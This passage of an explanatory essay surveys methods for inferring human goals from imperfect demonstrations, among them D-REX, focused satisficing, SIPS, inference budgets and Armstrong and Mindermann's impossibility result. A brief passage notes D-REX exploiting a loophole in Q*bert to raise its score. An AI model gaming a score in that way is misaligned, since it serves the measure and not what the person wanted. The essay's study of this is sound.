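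This approach can correct a shared mistake when the teachers all do the right thing but not enough of it. If every teacher runs too slowly, random actions will slow them further, so the learner can infer that speed is good and run faster than any of them. But if every teacher avoids a corridor that leads to something better, only the attempts degraded by random actions will enter it, and the learner will treat entering the corridor as a sign of poor performance.

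People can also rank the attempts, as in T-REX, an earlier method that D-REX builds on. A few rankings can be very informative. In an idealized case where each comparison rules out half of the remaining reward functions, seven comparisons rule out more than 99 percent of the original set. People may recognize a good result even if they would never have found the plan that produced it, so their rankings can correct a mistake that everyone makes when acting. The rankings fail if everyone makes the same mistake when judging, or if no attempt includes anything better than the usual behavior.

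*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that imitates demonstrations and also receives a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. Exploration could lead it to an option that every teacher overlooked. But the paper attributes the learner's gains over the demonstrations partly to the choice of tasks, in which seeking novelty also tends to earn real reward. The bonus would help little when novelty doesn't serve the person's goal, such as a quiet evening at home.

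### Doing better on every cost

These methods mostly treat teachers as people who are trying to do their best. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people who face hard decisions often look for a result that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, built a learning method on this idea. (Its lead author is Rushit Shah, not Rohin Shah.)

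The method needs a list of costs that the person would like to reduce. For landing a spacecraft, these might include the distance from the landing pad and how fast the craft spins. The learner does not need to know how much each cost matters. For cost k, it compares its own total fₖ with the demonstration's total gₖ and pays a penalty of

max(0, αₖ (fₖ − gₖ) + 1)

where αₖ is a positive number that sets the margin. The penalty is zero only if the learner's cost is lower than the demonstration's by at least 1/αₖ. If a landing is both closer to the pad and steadier than the person's own, she should prefer it whatever weight she gives to each. If it is closer but less steady, she might not. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues prove that when the penalty is zero for every cost, the learner's behavior is acceptable to anyone who found the demonstration acceptable, as long as their overall cost depends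 only on the listed costs and rises with each of them. Syed and Schapire's algorithm offers a similar guarantee, but only relative to the teacher's average performance.

Most versions of the method beat the average demonstration when the demonstrations came from imperfectly trained programs. The evidence from human demonstrations is weaker. Non-expert players used a game controller to land the simulated spacecraft and scored 173 on average. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues report that one of their five versions averaged 193, while the other four averaged 6 or less. The best single human landing scored 303.

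This approach can correct a mistake that everyone makes if the mistake is simply wasteful. If all the players land slowly and unsteadily, a machine can be quicker and steadier than any of them. But limited planners also make bad trades, such as giving up a large benefit later for a small one now. The machine would have to give up the immediate benefit to correct that mistake, which counts as doing worse under this approach.

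### Planning better for the same goal

Sometimes a teacher knows what to do but has poor tools for doing it. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied people who operate a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time. Their method assumes that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and does as well as the controls allow, but it doesn't require a description of the restrictions.

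The learner uses only the states the demonstrator passed through and ignores their actions. A state n steps from the end gets a score of δⁿ, where δ is between 0 and 1, so states closer to the goal score higher. The learner earns reward by moving to higher-scoring states. When it leaves the demonstrated path and later returns to states whose scores it can estimate confidently, it fills in scores for the unfamiliar states in between, which lets it discover shortcuts.

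In one test, the demonstrators could move only horizontally and vertically and followed two edges of a grid. The learner could also move diagonally and found the direct route across the middle. On a real robot arm, the learner finished a task in 12 seconds, while a program trained to copy the demonstrators' actions took 100 seconds.

The method of Li and colleagues works even if every demonstrator takes the same slow route, because the learner keeps their destination and plans its own way there. But the method can't help if they all stop in the wrong place, so a learner that observed people settling for the apple would only reach the apple faster.

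Planning better in a new setting depends on a similar assumption. Suppose a woman always finds the best route across her village but gets lost in the city. A learner could treat her village routes as optimal, infer from them what she cares about, and then plan much better city routes than she could. The learner would contain no model of her limits. But whoever decided to train it only on the village routes must have judged where her planning was reliable, and that judgment is a simple model of her limits.

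### Goals that a computer can check

All the methods above try to learn from people who pursue a goal imperfectly. In some fields a machine doesn't need to do this, because a computer can check whether a result is correct. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

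The 17-million-line proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

No mathematician had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, so everyone shared this limit. Nobody had to explain those failures to recognize a successful proof. Lean applies the same rules to every step, whoever or whatever wrote it. In effect, it provides a reward function that gives 1 for a complete, valid proof and 0 for anything else. A machine can use such a check to discard its failed attempts without inferring what any mathematician wants. Chess programs that learned by playing against themselves had the same advantage. For goals like these, a machine doesn't need to model human limits to do better than people.

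Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must still confirm that the statement expresses what they want proved, the Riemann hypothesis. They can do this because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it should mean.

For most of what people want, nobody can write such a statement. Christiano gives the example of designing a city. A computer can check whether a plan stays within budget or leaves enough room for fire engines, but it has no test for whether the residents will be glad to live there.

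The limits that affect a person's behavior can also affect her judgment, so asking her which plan she prefers may not avoid the need to model them. Suppose plan A gives her a benefit of 3 now and a loss of 10 later, while plan B gives her benefits of 1 now and 5 later. If she looks only one step ahead, she will prefer plan A, even though its total value is −7 and plan B's is 6. A machine that searched through more plans for the one she liked best would find larger immediate benefits, regardless of the later losses. In contrast, trying more proofs does not make an invalid one valid.

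She could wait and judge the results instead. This helps when the results come quickly and she can try several plans, as with recipes or driving routes. It helps much less when she is choosing a career or a city to live in, because the results take decades and she never finds out how the alternatives would have gone.

Many goals can be only partly checked. A computer can count points in Q*bert, and D-REX's use of the loophole was very successful by that measure. A player who only wanted a high score might be delighted, while one who wanted to see the game played well would probably feel cheated. The machine can't determine from the score which kind of player it is working for.

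The table lists what each method relies on in place of an explicit limits model.

| Method | What it assumes | Can it correct a mistake that everyone makes? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | People make different mistakes | No, it makes the mistake more often |
| Selecting by topic | People write more about what they know | No, somebody has to be right |
| Combining knowledge | Different people hold correct pieces of the answer | It can fill a shared gap, but may not correct a shared false belief |
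| Estimating skill (ILEED) | Mistakes are random, and some teachers make fewer | No, it treats the mistake as skill |
| Estimating skill and bias (IRLEED) | Teachers have different biases | No, the mistake becomes part of the inferred goal |
| Adding noise (D-REX) | Random actions make performance worse | Yes, if people are heading the right way but not far enough |
| Human rankings | People judge results better than they act | Yes, if they judge correctly and some attempt avoids the mistake |
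| Seeking novelty | Unfamiliar states tend to be rewarding | Only if that happens to be true |
| Reducing every cost (focused satisficing) | The designer can list every cost that matters | Yes, if the mistake is pure waste |
| Using more options | The demonstrator reaches the right goal | Yes, if only the route is wrong |
| Planning in a new setting | The person planned well where the learner observed them | Yes, if the mistake occurs only in the new setting |
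| Checking success directly | A computer can recognize success | Yes |

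## How goals are inferred from people who plan imperfectly

None of those methods reliably corrects a mistake that everyone makes while pursuing a goal no computer can check. Christiano's argument points to another approach, inferring what people were trying to do from how they failed. Small children can do this in simple cases.

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff describes testing forty 18-month-olds with five toys he had built for the experiment, so no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart. Another ten watched the adult try three times, with a hand slipping off the end each time. The adult showed no frustration and said nothing about the task. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

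The children who had seen only failures completed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, and those who had seen it succeed did so in 38 of 50. Children who had seen no demonstration completed it in 12 of 50. Another group, who watched the adult handle the toys with no particular aim, completed it in 10 of 50. Nine of the ten children in that group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements. So toddlers do copy movements with no obvious purpose, but those who saw the failed attempts went almost straight to the act the adult never completed.

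In a second experiment, mechanical pincers made the same movements as the adult's hands, including slipping off the dumbbell. Of the children who watched the pincers, 10 percent pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60 percent of those who watched a person. Most children did not infer the goal from the movements alone; they also needed to assume that whatever was moving had a goal.

The adult's failures were mostly easy to interpret, though. When he pretended to miss a button with a stick, he missed to the left, then to the right, then too high. These look like random slips, which a learner that models people as noisily rational can also handle. It is harder to infer the goal of someone who fails because she did not think far enough ahead, since she may fail in the same way every time.

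A study of such failures can test whether a model predicts what a person will do, whether it identifies her goal, and whether a machine can then pursue that goal better than she did. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. With the dumbbell, the toddlers did better than the adult they watched, but six of the ten who saw an adult fit a plastic square over a peg could not do it themselves because their hands were too clumsy.

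### Simulating a limited planner

A machine can infer a goal from a planning failure by simulating a limited planner. For each goal the person might have, it simulates someone with limited foresight trying to reach that goal, then checks which simulations do what the person did. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as before, with a limited planner supplying the likelihood:

P(goal | behavior) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(behavior | plan) × P(plan | goal, limits)

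The sum runs over the plans the person might have made. Some of those plans are bad, so a person's failure to reach a goal can count as evidence that they had that goal.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an algorithm of this kind called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). One of their test puzzles is a maze with three colored gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then is gone. The algorithm assumes that a player moves through the maze as follows:

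1. She draws a search budget at random, which is the number of positions she will consider before she acts. With the settings in the main tests, it averages 38.
2. She searches for a route to her gem. For each position s she adds the steps needed to get there, c(s), to a rough guess of the distance left, h(s), which may ignore walls and locked doors. She considers next the positions where this total looks small, with probability proportional to exp(−(c(s) + h(s))/γ). A larger γ makes her search more haphazard.
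3. When she finds the gem or uses up her budget, she stops searching and adopts the route to the last position she considered. This may be only part of the way.
4. She follows that route without further thought until it ends or something unexpected happens. Then she draws a new budget and plans again.

The algorithm tracks many hypotheses at once, called particles. Each consists of a goal and a plan the player might be following to reach it. Whenever the player moves, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out, compares each plan with the move, and reduces the weight of hypotheses whose plans don't match it. The probability of a goal is its share of the total weight. Suppose the algorithm starts with ten equally weighted hypotheses for each gem, and the player's next move fits four of the blue ones, one of the yellow ones and none of the red ones. If the hypotheses that don't fit lose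 nearly all their weight, the blue gem has a probability of about 80 percent.

When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the algorithm can copy them, drop those with little weight, and try new goals and plans. This can bring back a goal it dropped too early.

This method saves a great deal of computation, because the algorithm never has to solve the whole maze. Vikash Mansinghka, one of its developers, says in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that to infer people's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do". A machine does need to plan further ahead to reach the gem when the player can't, but only for the goal it has inferred.

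### The wasted key

In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, a simulated player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one locked door. The player picks up a key, walks past the red gem's door and unlocks the first door on the way to the blue gem. The player should have collected two other keys first and is now stuck.

When the player picks up the key, SIPS can't yet infer which gem the player wants. It rules out red when the player walks past the red gem's door, and it infers blue when the player opens the first door. A shortsighted player who wanted the blue gem might well open that door to get closer to it, while a player who wanted another gem would have little reason to.

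An observer who assumes noisy rationality can treat a person's mistake as evidence against the goal they are pursuing. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed 18 people a similar failure, this time by a player who wanted the red gem. The people recognized the goal as soon as the player opened the first door, and a model with limited planning inferred it at the same point. The noisily rational model instead assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, the only gem the player could still reach without a key. Under that model, players value every move correctly, so they are unlikely to lock themselves out of what they want.

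In both mazes, the move that reveals the player's goal also makes that goal unreachable. A machine watching the player could apply what it learned to the next maze, but to help in the current one, it would have to intervene before that move, while it was still unsure what the player wanted.

### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which assumes noisy rationality and calculates the value of every state for every possible goal before it starts inferring goals. In large puzzles this calculation often failed to converge, so they also tested an "oracle" version that concentrated its calculations on the states the player would visit. This version was given those states in advance, which no real observer could be.

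The four test puzzles were a taxi picking up a passenger, the gem maze, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and a simulated attack on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first at the halfway point of the behavior, and its average computing time per step.

| Puzzle | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
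| Gem maze (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7 s |
| Word blocks (5 goals) | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Server attack (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the gem maze and the server attack. According to MIT CSAIL's summary, SIPS was 20 to 150 times faster and identified the goal 75 percent of the time.

These results are better evidence that SIPS saves computation than that its account of human mistakes is right. The oracle version also assumes noisy rationality, yet it easily beat SIPS on the server attack and nearly matched it on the word blocks. The imperfect simulated players also planned exactly as SIPS assumes, with the same settings, which gave SIPS an advantage it would not have with real people. However, SIPS did well in a small test with five people. Three-quarters of the way through their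 moves, it ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the gem maze and 73 percent of the time with the word blocks.

SIPS's inferences also resembled those of human observers. Eight people watched ten routes through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their average judgments correlated with those of SIPS at 0.89 and with those of oracle Bayesian IRL at 0.51. In one case the player set off, then turned back for a key. For both the people and SIPS, this was evidence that the player wanted the blue gem. Bayesian IRL still favored the yellow one, because a noisily rational player might undo a move by accident.

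### Mistaken goals and mistaken actions

SIPS explains failure only by limited planning. Alanqary and colleagues added two other mistakes: a person may briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, or may do something other than what she planned. In the version that best matched human judgments of the word blocks, a person had a 20 percent chance at each step of scrambling the right word in her mind, or of correcting it if it was already scrambled.

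In one test, a simulated player stacked the blocks to spell "paer". The 27 people watching concluded that the player wanted to spell "pear", and the extended model inferred the same goal. The noisily rational model assigned a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all the examples, the extended model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 in the gem maze and 0.86 with the word blocks, higher than for any simpler model. But the simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. When players in the maze took only a few false steps, models with only random slips matched people's judgments best. With the word blocks, the noisily rational model did well even when the players had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this was because the players had to undo only one or two moves, so their bad plans looked like slips. Modeling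 cognitive limits in detail seems to matter most when a bad plan lasts a long time or can't be undone, as with the wasted key.

The people in these experiments often inferred the goal without knowing what had gone wrong. They noticed a player's mistake 81 percent of the time in the maze and 70 percent with the word blocks, but correctly identified accidental actions only 20 percent of the time. A machine might likewise infer the right goal but explain the failure incorrectly, and it would still need the right explanation to decide whether to offer the person a reminder or a better plan.

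### Learning how much a person computes

SIPS needs someone to choose the typical size of the search budget. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, developed a way to learn the budget from behavior, along with the reward function. The probability that a person takes action a in state s is

π(a|s) = Σ p(b|η) × π(a|s; R, b)

Here b is a computing budget, such as the number of steps the person looks ahead, and π(a|s; R, b) is the probability that someone with reward function R and budget b takes action a in state s. p(b|η) is how often the person uses each budget, and η can differ between people or groups. The learner searches for the R and η that make the observed behavior most probable.

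In the apple and cake example, suppose the person usually looks one step ahead but one time in ten looks far enough to see the cake beyond the corridor. The formula then gives her a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 of taking the apple in situation 1. In situation 2, where both foods are next to her, she takes the cake however far ahead she looks, so the probability of taking the apple is zero. The learner can now explain both patterns with one reward function, which the simple noisily rational learner could not do.

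Trying every budget separately could take a very long time. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planning methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer, with each round of computation building on the one before. A single run up to the largest budget therefore gives the predictions for all the smaller ones.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 percent for a noisily rational model. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from mistakes about how much each exit was worth. The method inferred the agents' planning depths more accurately than their goals, even though it used the same planning procedure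 as the agents.

The next test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a color and another has to pick it out from three. A speaker can just name the color or also consider how the listener might misunderstand. The model has to infer the speaker's goal, which is the color they want to convey. Learning the budgets made almost no difference to its accuracy. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model identified the right color 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for the noisily rational version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than that version, at 82.7 percent compared with 83.5. The budgets it learned did make sense, since the weakest players seemed only to name the color, while stronger players sometimes considered the listener too.

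In chess, the method predicted 44.2 percent of human moves, compared with 42.1 percent for a program that imitated players without search and 43.8 percent for the best existing kind of search model. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as we would expect if they measured how much people think. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess results don't show whether the method can discover a goal.

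### Forgetting

A person who plans well may still fail because she has forgotten something. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models this with simulated users in a T-shaped maze. An object in a side room shows which arm of the T the user should go to. At every step, each memory of seeing the object has some chance of disappearing. The user does the best she can with what she still remembers.

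A user's behavior depends on how quickly she forgets. With perfect memory, she looks at the object once and goes straight to the correct arm. With a 40 percent chance of forgetting at each step, a single memory has about an 8 percent chance of lasting five steps, so she learns to look at the object several times. At 70 percent she goes back to check again, and at 100 percent she guesses without looking. Someone who assumes she has perfect memory would see the return trips as pointless, or might infer that she likes the side room.

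The learner simulates many versions of what the user might remember at each of a range of possible forgetting rates. It then gives more weight to the rates that best predict her actions. After 100 steps, its estimate was off by less than one percentage point on average. Similar rates, such as 40 and 60 percent, took a while to tell apart because they often lead to the same actions.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that used these estimates to decide when to give users hints. But the assistant was given the user's destination at the start, so it did not have to infer the goal. The researchers describe which hints it gave, but not how much more often users succeeded with its help.

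How much behavior reveals about a person's limits also depends on the task. If every choice pays off immediately, someone who looks one step ahead acts just like someone who looks three steps ahead. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, looked for tasks that separate such people. Their simulated agents paid to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, then chose a path through it. The agents differed in how far ahead they planned and how many uncovered rewards they could remember. Dubey and colleagues scored each tree by how much it should reduce uncertainty about these limits, on average:

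expected information = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

No tree was best on every measure used. In these experiments, too, the learner knew what the agents wanted and only had to infer their limits. Other researchers have estimated what people fail to notice, a different kind of limit, as in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025).

### Foresight that changes with the situation

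The same person may look far ahead at one moment and hardly at all the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built this variation into IRL and tested it on people in two computer games. In one, 52 participants crossed a busy road within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 drove on a three-lane highway and tried to overtake other cars.

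Kim and colleagues started from the standard method, adversarial IRL, which trains two systems against each other. One learns a reward function that separates participants' actions from the machine's, while the other learns to act to earn that reward. Kim and colleagues replaced the single acting system with four that share one reward function. Each adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate of later rewards. On the highway, these periods ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another component learns how much weight to give each of the four systems in each situation.

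The new method predicted 64.7 percent of pedestrians' actions on road layouts and traffic scenarios that were not in its training data, compared with 54.9 percent for the standard method. For drivers, it predicted 71.8 percent, compared with 62.9 percent. A version with a single fixed period of foresight predicted 61.0 percent for pedestrians and 65.4 percent for drivers, so letting foresight vary accounted for some of the improvement for pedestrians and most of it for drivers.

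The inferred goals changed much less. The reward functions from the new and standard methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Running the same method twice gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.88, which is only slightly higher. The better predictions therefore came mainly from modeling how people act more accurately rather than from inferring different goals. The standard method may already have identified people's goals well enough in these games, or both methods may have made the same errors, and comparing their reward functions can't show which is true.

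The reward functions captured more than people's habits. In all ten kinds of road situation that Kim and colleagues examined, both methods gave a higher reward for walking forward than for standing still, although participants stood still more often in six of them. This is consistent with people wanting to cross but waiting for a gap in the traffic. Since the standard method produced the same pattern, it is not evidence that modeling foresight helps identify goals.

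A learner also doesn't need a reward function to predict people well in these games. A program that only copied participants' actions predicted 68.9 percent of them on the road and 79.4 percent on the highway, more than any method that learned a reward.

It is also unclear how well the inferred foresight measures a real cognitive limit. Pedestrians whose foresight varied less tended to be more anxious, but this link was weak and no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for participants' scores. On the highway, their measure of how foresight changed near another car varied considerably between training runs.

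### Doing better than the person

Kim and colleagues judged their method partly by how closely its success rate matched each participant's. By this measure, a machine that crossed the road safely more often than the participant would count as worse. The measure is sensible for a study of human behavior, but it means the study could not show a machine doing better than people.

The other machine studies leave the same gap, as the table shows.

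| Study | Predicting behavior | Identifying the goal | Pursuing it better than the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Not the main test | Yes, from 3 to 20 given options | Not tested |
| Alanqary and colleagues | Not the main test | Yes, much as human observers do | Not tested |
| Jacob and colleagues | Much better in mazes, slightly better in chess | Imperfect in mazes, no clear gain with colors, assumed in chess | Not tested |
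| Zhu and colleagues | Used to infer forgetting | Known in advance | Gave hints, but no comparison with unaided users |
| Dubey and colleagues | Used to infer foresight and memory | Known in advance | Not tested |
| Kim and colleagues | Better than standard IRL, worse than copying | Similar to standard IRL, correctness unknown | Not tested |

None of these six studies shows a machine inferring a goal from someone who planned badly and then achieving that goal better than the person did. The toddlers with the dumbbell came closer because they did better than an adult who had failed, but the adult was only pretending to fail.

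The gem maze would be a good place to try it because the experimenters know which gem each player wants. Halfway through a player's moves, SIPS identified the right gem 74 percent of the time. A machine that always fetched the gem SIPS ranked first and never got stuck would do better than a player who reaches the right gem half the time, but worse than one who reaches it nine times in ten.

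## Telling a cognitive limit from a preference

Every machine in those studies started with a model of human planning that its designers had written. Even Jacob and colleagues' method, which learns the size of a person's computing budget, assumes that people plan within budgets. Nobody could list every way people fall short, so it would help if a machine could learn a model of people's limits from their behavior, along with the goal.

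### Knowing everything a person would do

In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation. The question is whether it could find a reasonable approximation, in any reasonable form, to what the person wants.

Besides her past choices, such a table lists what she would do if someone showed her the winning move, paid her to play differently or asked what she was trying to achieve. In 2015 Christiano considered the problem wide open and thought it would be very hard even when the person was making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

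He was unsure whether progress in AI would make the problem easier. Cognitive scientists might find an answer, but he thought they were more likely to conclude that the question "wasn't well defined". He wrote that if the human brain optimizes anything, the best guess is probably something like reproductive success, which is not the answer he was looking for.

### Any goal can explain any behavior

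Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't work out what a person wants from their policy alone, because for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner p that returns the policy π whatever reward function R it receives. Since p(R) = π for every R, observing π alone can't reveal R. For example, if a woman always takes the apple but plans in a way that ignores what she wants, she might want apples, cake or something else.

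IRL researchers already knew of other ambiguities, but those are less serious. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best choices unchanged. Other ambiguities about an optimal person disappear once the learner has observed her in enough different environments. But when a person's cognitive limits are also unknown, even complete information about what she would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

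The possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. A short argument shows why. Write V(π, R) for the value of policy π under reward function R. Let D be the largest possible regret, and suppose that policy w has this regret under R:

D = V(best, R) − V(w, R)

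If the machine follows policy m, its regret under R is V(best, R) − V(m, R). Under −R every value changes sign, so its regret is at least V(m, R) − V(w, R). The two regrets add up to at least D, so one of them must be at least D/2. If the worst possible policy would leave a person 100 worse off than the best one, the machine can't rule out that its own policy will leave her at least 50 worse off.

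### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its goal looks contrived, and scientists usually choose simple explanations over contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this habit, known as Occam's razor, would let the learner tell a cognitive limit from a preference. They measured the complexity K of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

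Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A fourth reverses the true explanation and is about as simple as the true one.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine pursuing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
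| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Never do what the person does |
| The true planner, working from a reversed goal | The true reward function with its sign reversed | Whatever is worst for the person |

All four reproduce the person's behavior exactly. The planner that ignores rewards does so by definition. The planner that seeks the highest immediate reward finds only one action worth 1, which is the person's own, and the planner that seeks the lowest finds only one action worth −1, which is again hers. For the reversed explanation, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function and then plans as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

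(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

To see why the absurd explanations are simple, start with the shortest program that outputs any planner and reward function fitting the behavior. A few more lines can apply that planner to that reward function, which gives π. A few more can turn π into any of the three absurd explanations. If these additions have length c, then

K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(simplest explanation) + c

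Reversing the true explanation takes only two changes of sign, so its complexity also differs from the original's by at most c.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning those that can express such small steps in short programs. This condition matters because a program's length depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is written "0" and every other explanation is very long. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages.

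The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is an unproven conjecture, supported by informal arguments. A true account of a person's planning would have to include her biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about which behavior is irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, so choosing one explanation requires information that the behavior doesn't contain. People have looked for a simple method of choosing for thousands of years without finding one.

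The case against Occam's razor does not depend on this conjecture, which implies that a learner that prefers simple explanations will favor an absurd one. Even if the conjecture is false, the true explanation is about as simple as the absurd ones. In either case, the true explanation is also about as simple as its own reverse.

Yet people work out each other's goals all the time, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not get these from observation alone. Meltzoff's toddlers seem to have made such an assumption when they treated a slipping hand as a failed attempt but mostly did not treat slipping pincers that way.

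### Kasparov and the obvious move

Russell accepts the logic but isn't worried by it. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he pointed out that if Garry Kasparov had wanted to lose, his decision-making must have been so perverse that he kept playing the best moves he could find. His reactions would also have to be reversed, so that he jumped for joy when winning made him miserable. Russell traces the problem to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who called it radical interpretation.

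He replies that such stories make the word "preference" meaningless. If a chess player sees that he can checkmate his opponent in one move but resigns, and does this every time he has an obvious win, it makes no sense to say that he wants to win. Likewise, someone who keeps choosing a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal does not secretly prefer coal.

Russell assumes that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which he calls minimal rationality. An observer can then use easy cases to interpret hard ones. A chess player who always takes a checkmate in one move wants to win, so if he passes up a checkmate in five, he probably did not see it.

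Russell said that he and Armstrong probably differ mostly in emphasis, and this seems right. Minimal rationality is a useful normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for. It excludes both explanations in which the person seeks what she least wants, since such a person would take the worse option even in obvious cases. It also counts against the explanation in which she wants nothing, because she would then have no reason to take the $1,000 bill every time.

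Assuming that people make easy choices correctly doesn't exclude a person who gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, because all of her choices are easy and she makes every one correctly. To exclude her, a learner must also assume that people's wants stay much the same across situations, so that a cake on the table and a cake at the end of a corridor are worth about the same. That is usually reasonable, but it would be wrong about someone who hates walking down corridors.

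### Goals that never become an easy choice

Chess suits Russell's argument because a player who wants to win will sometimes be one move from winning. Many of the goals that worried Christiano are never that close to being achieved. When a woman chooses between job offers, apartments or candidates for mayor, she can easily compare the immediate effects but not the distant ones. If she takes the higher of two salaries, she probably likes money, but her choice doesn't show how much time with her children she would give up for it over thirty years.

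Hard choices reveal little about what a person values, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two options differ in value by 8, and the learner has no idea which is better for the person choosing. Under the noisily rational model, each choice the person makes multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by exp(8/T), where T is larger for harder choices. For an easy choice with T = 1, one observation gives odds of about 3,000 to 1.

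Rohin Shah's suggestion that people choose less reliably when a task needs more computation amounts to raising T for hard choices. At T = 80, she picks the better option only 52.5 percent of the time, and each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers the option she picked by about 1.1. The learner would need to watch about 590 such choices to expect odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the option she actually prefers. Most people choose a career only a few times. The calculation also assumes that her errors are random.

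Putting a distant goal into words makes the choice look easier than it is. Almost everyone would rather be healthy than ill at seventy, but that doesn't show how much they would give up to be healthy. A realistic question is whether a glass of wine every evening for forty years is worth a slightly higher risk of disease, which is hard to answer.

In an interview, Russell describes another obstacle. People choose within a hierarchy of commitments, which he considers their biggest departure from rationality. He could have been trading stocks or protesting against climate change at the time, but he was talking because he had agreed to the interview, and he had agreed because he had written a book. In principle, he had to decide how to use about 600 muscles until the end of the universe. Nobody can solve that problem, so he considered only what to say next.

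An observer who ignored these commitments might conclude that Russell did not care about the climate. His easy choices that afternoon showed what he preferred as a guest on a podcast. To learn what he wanted from his life, the observer would need to understand why he made the hard choices to take on his larger commitments.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues asked how little a learner could assume and still recover the reward function. They represented the demonstrator's planner with a neural network that takes a grid and a set of rewards and returns a policy. The network is modeled on the standard method of repeatedly updating each state's value, but it learns the details of the update from data.

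If the rewards are known, a learner can adjust this network until it predicts the demonstrator's moves. If the network is assumed to be accurate, the learner can instead adjust its estimate of the rewards until the predicted moves match the real ones.

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. This is not enough to identify the demonstrator's preferences, because a person who always maximizes a reward R behaves exactly like one who always minimizes −R. They therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

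- **Known rewards.** Algorithm 1 receives the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. It learns the planner from those, then uses it to infer the rewards on the remaining 1,000.
- **Near-optimal planning.** Algorithm 2 receives no rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

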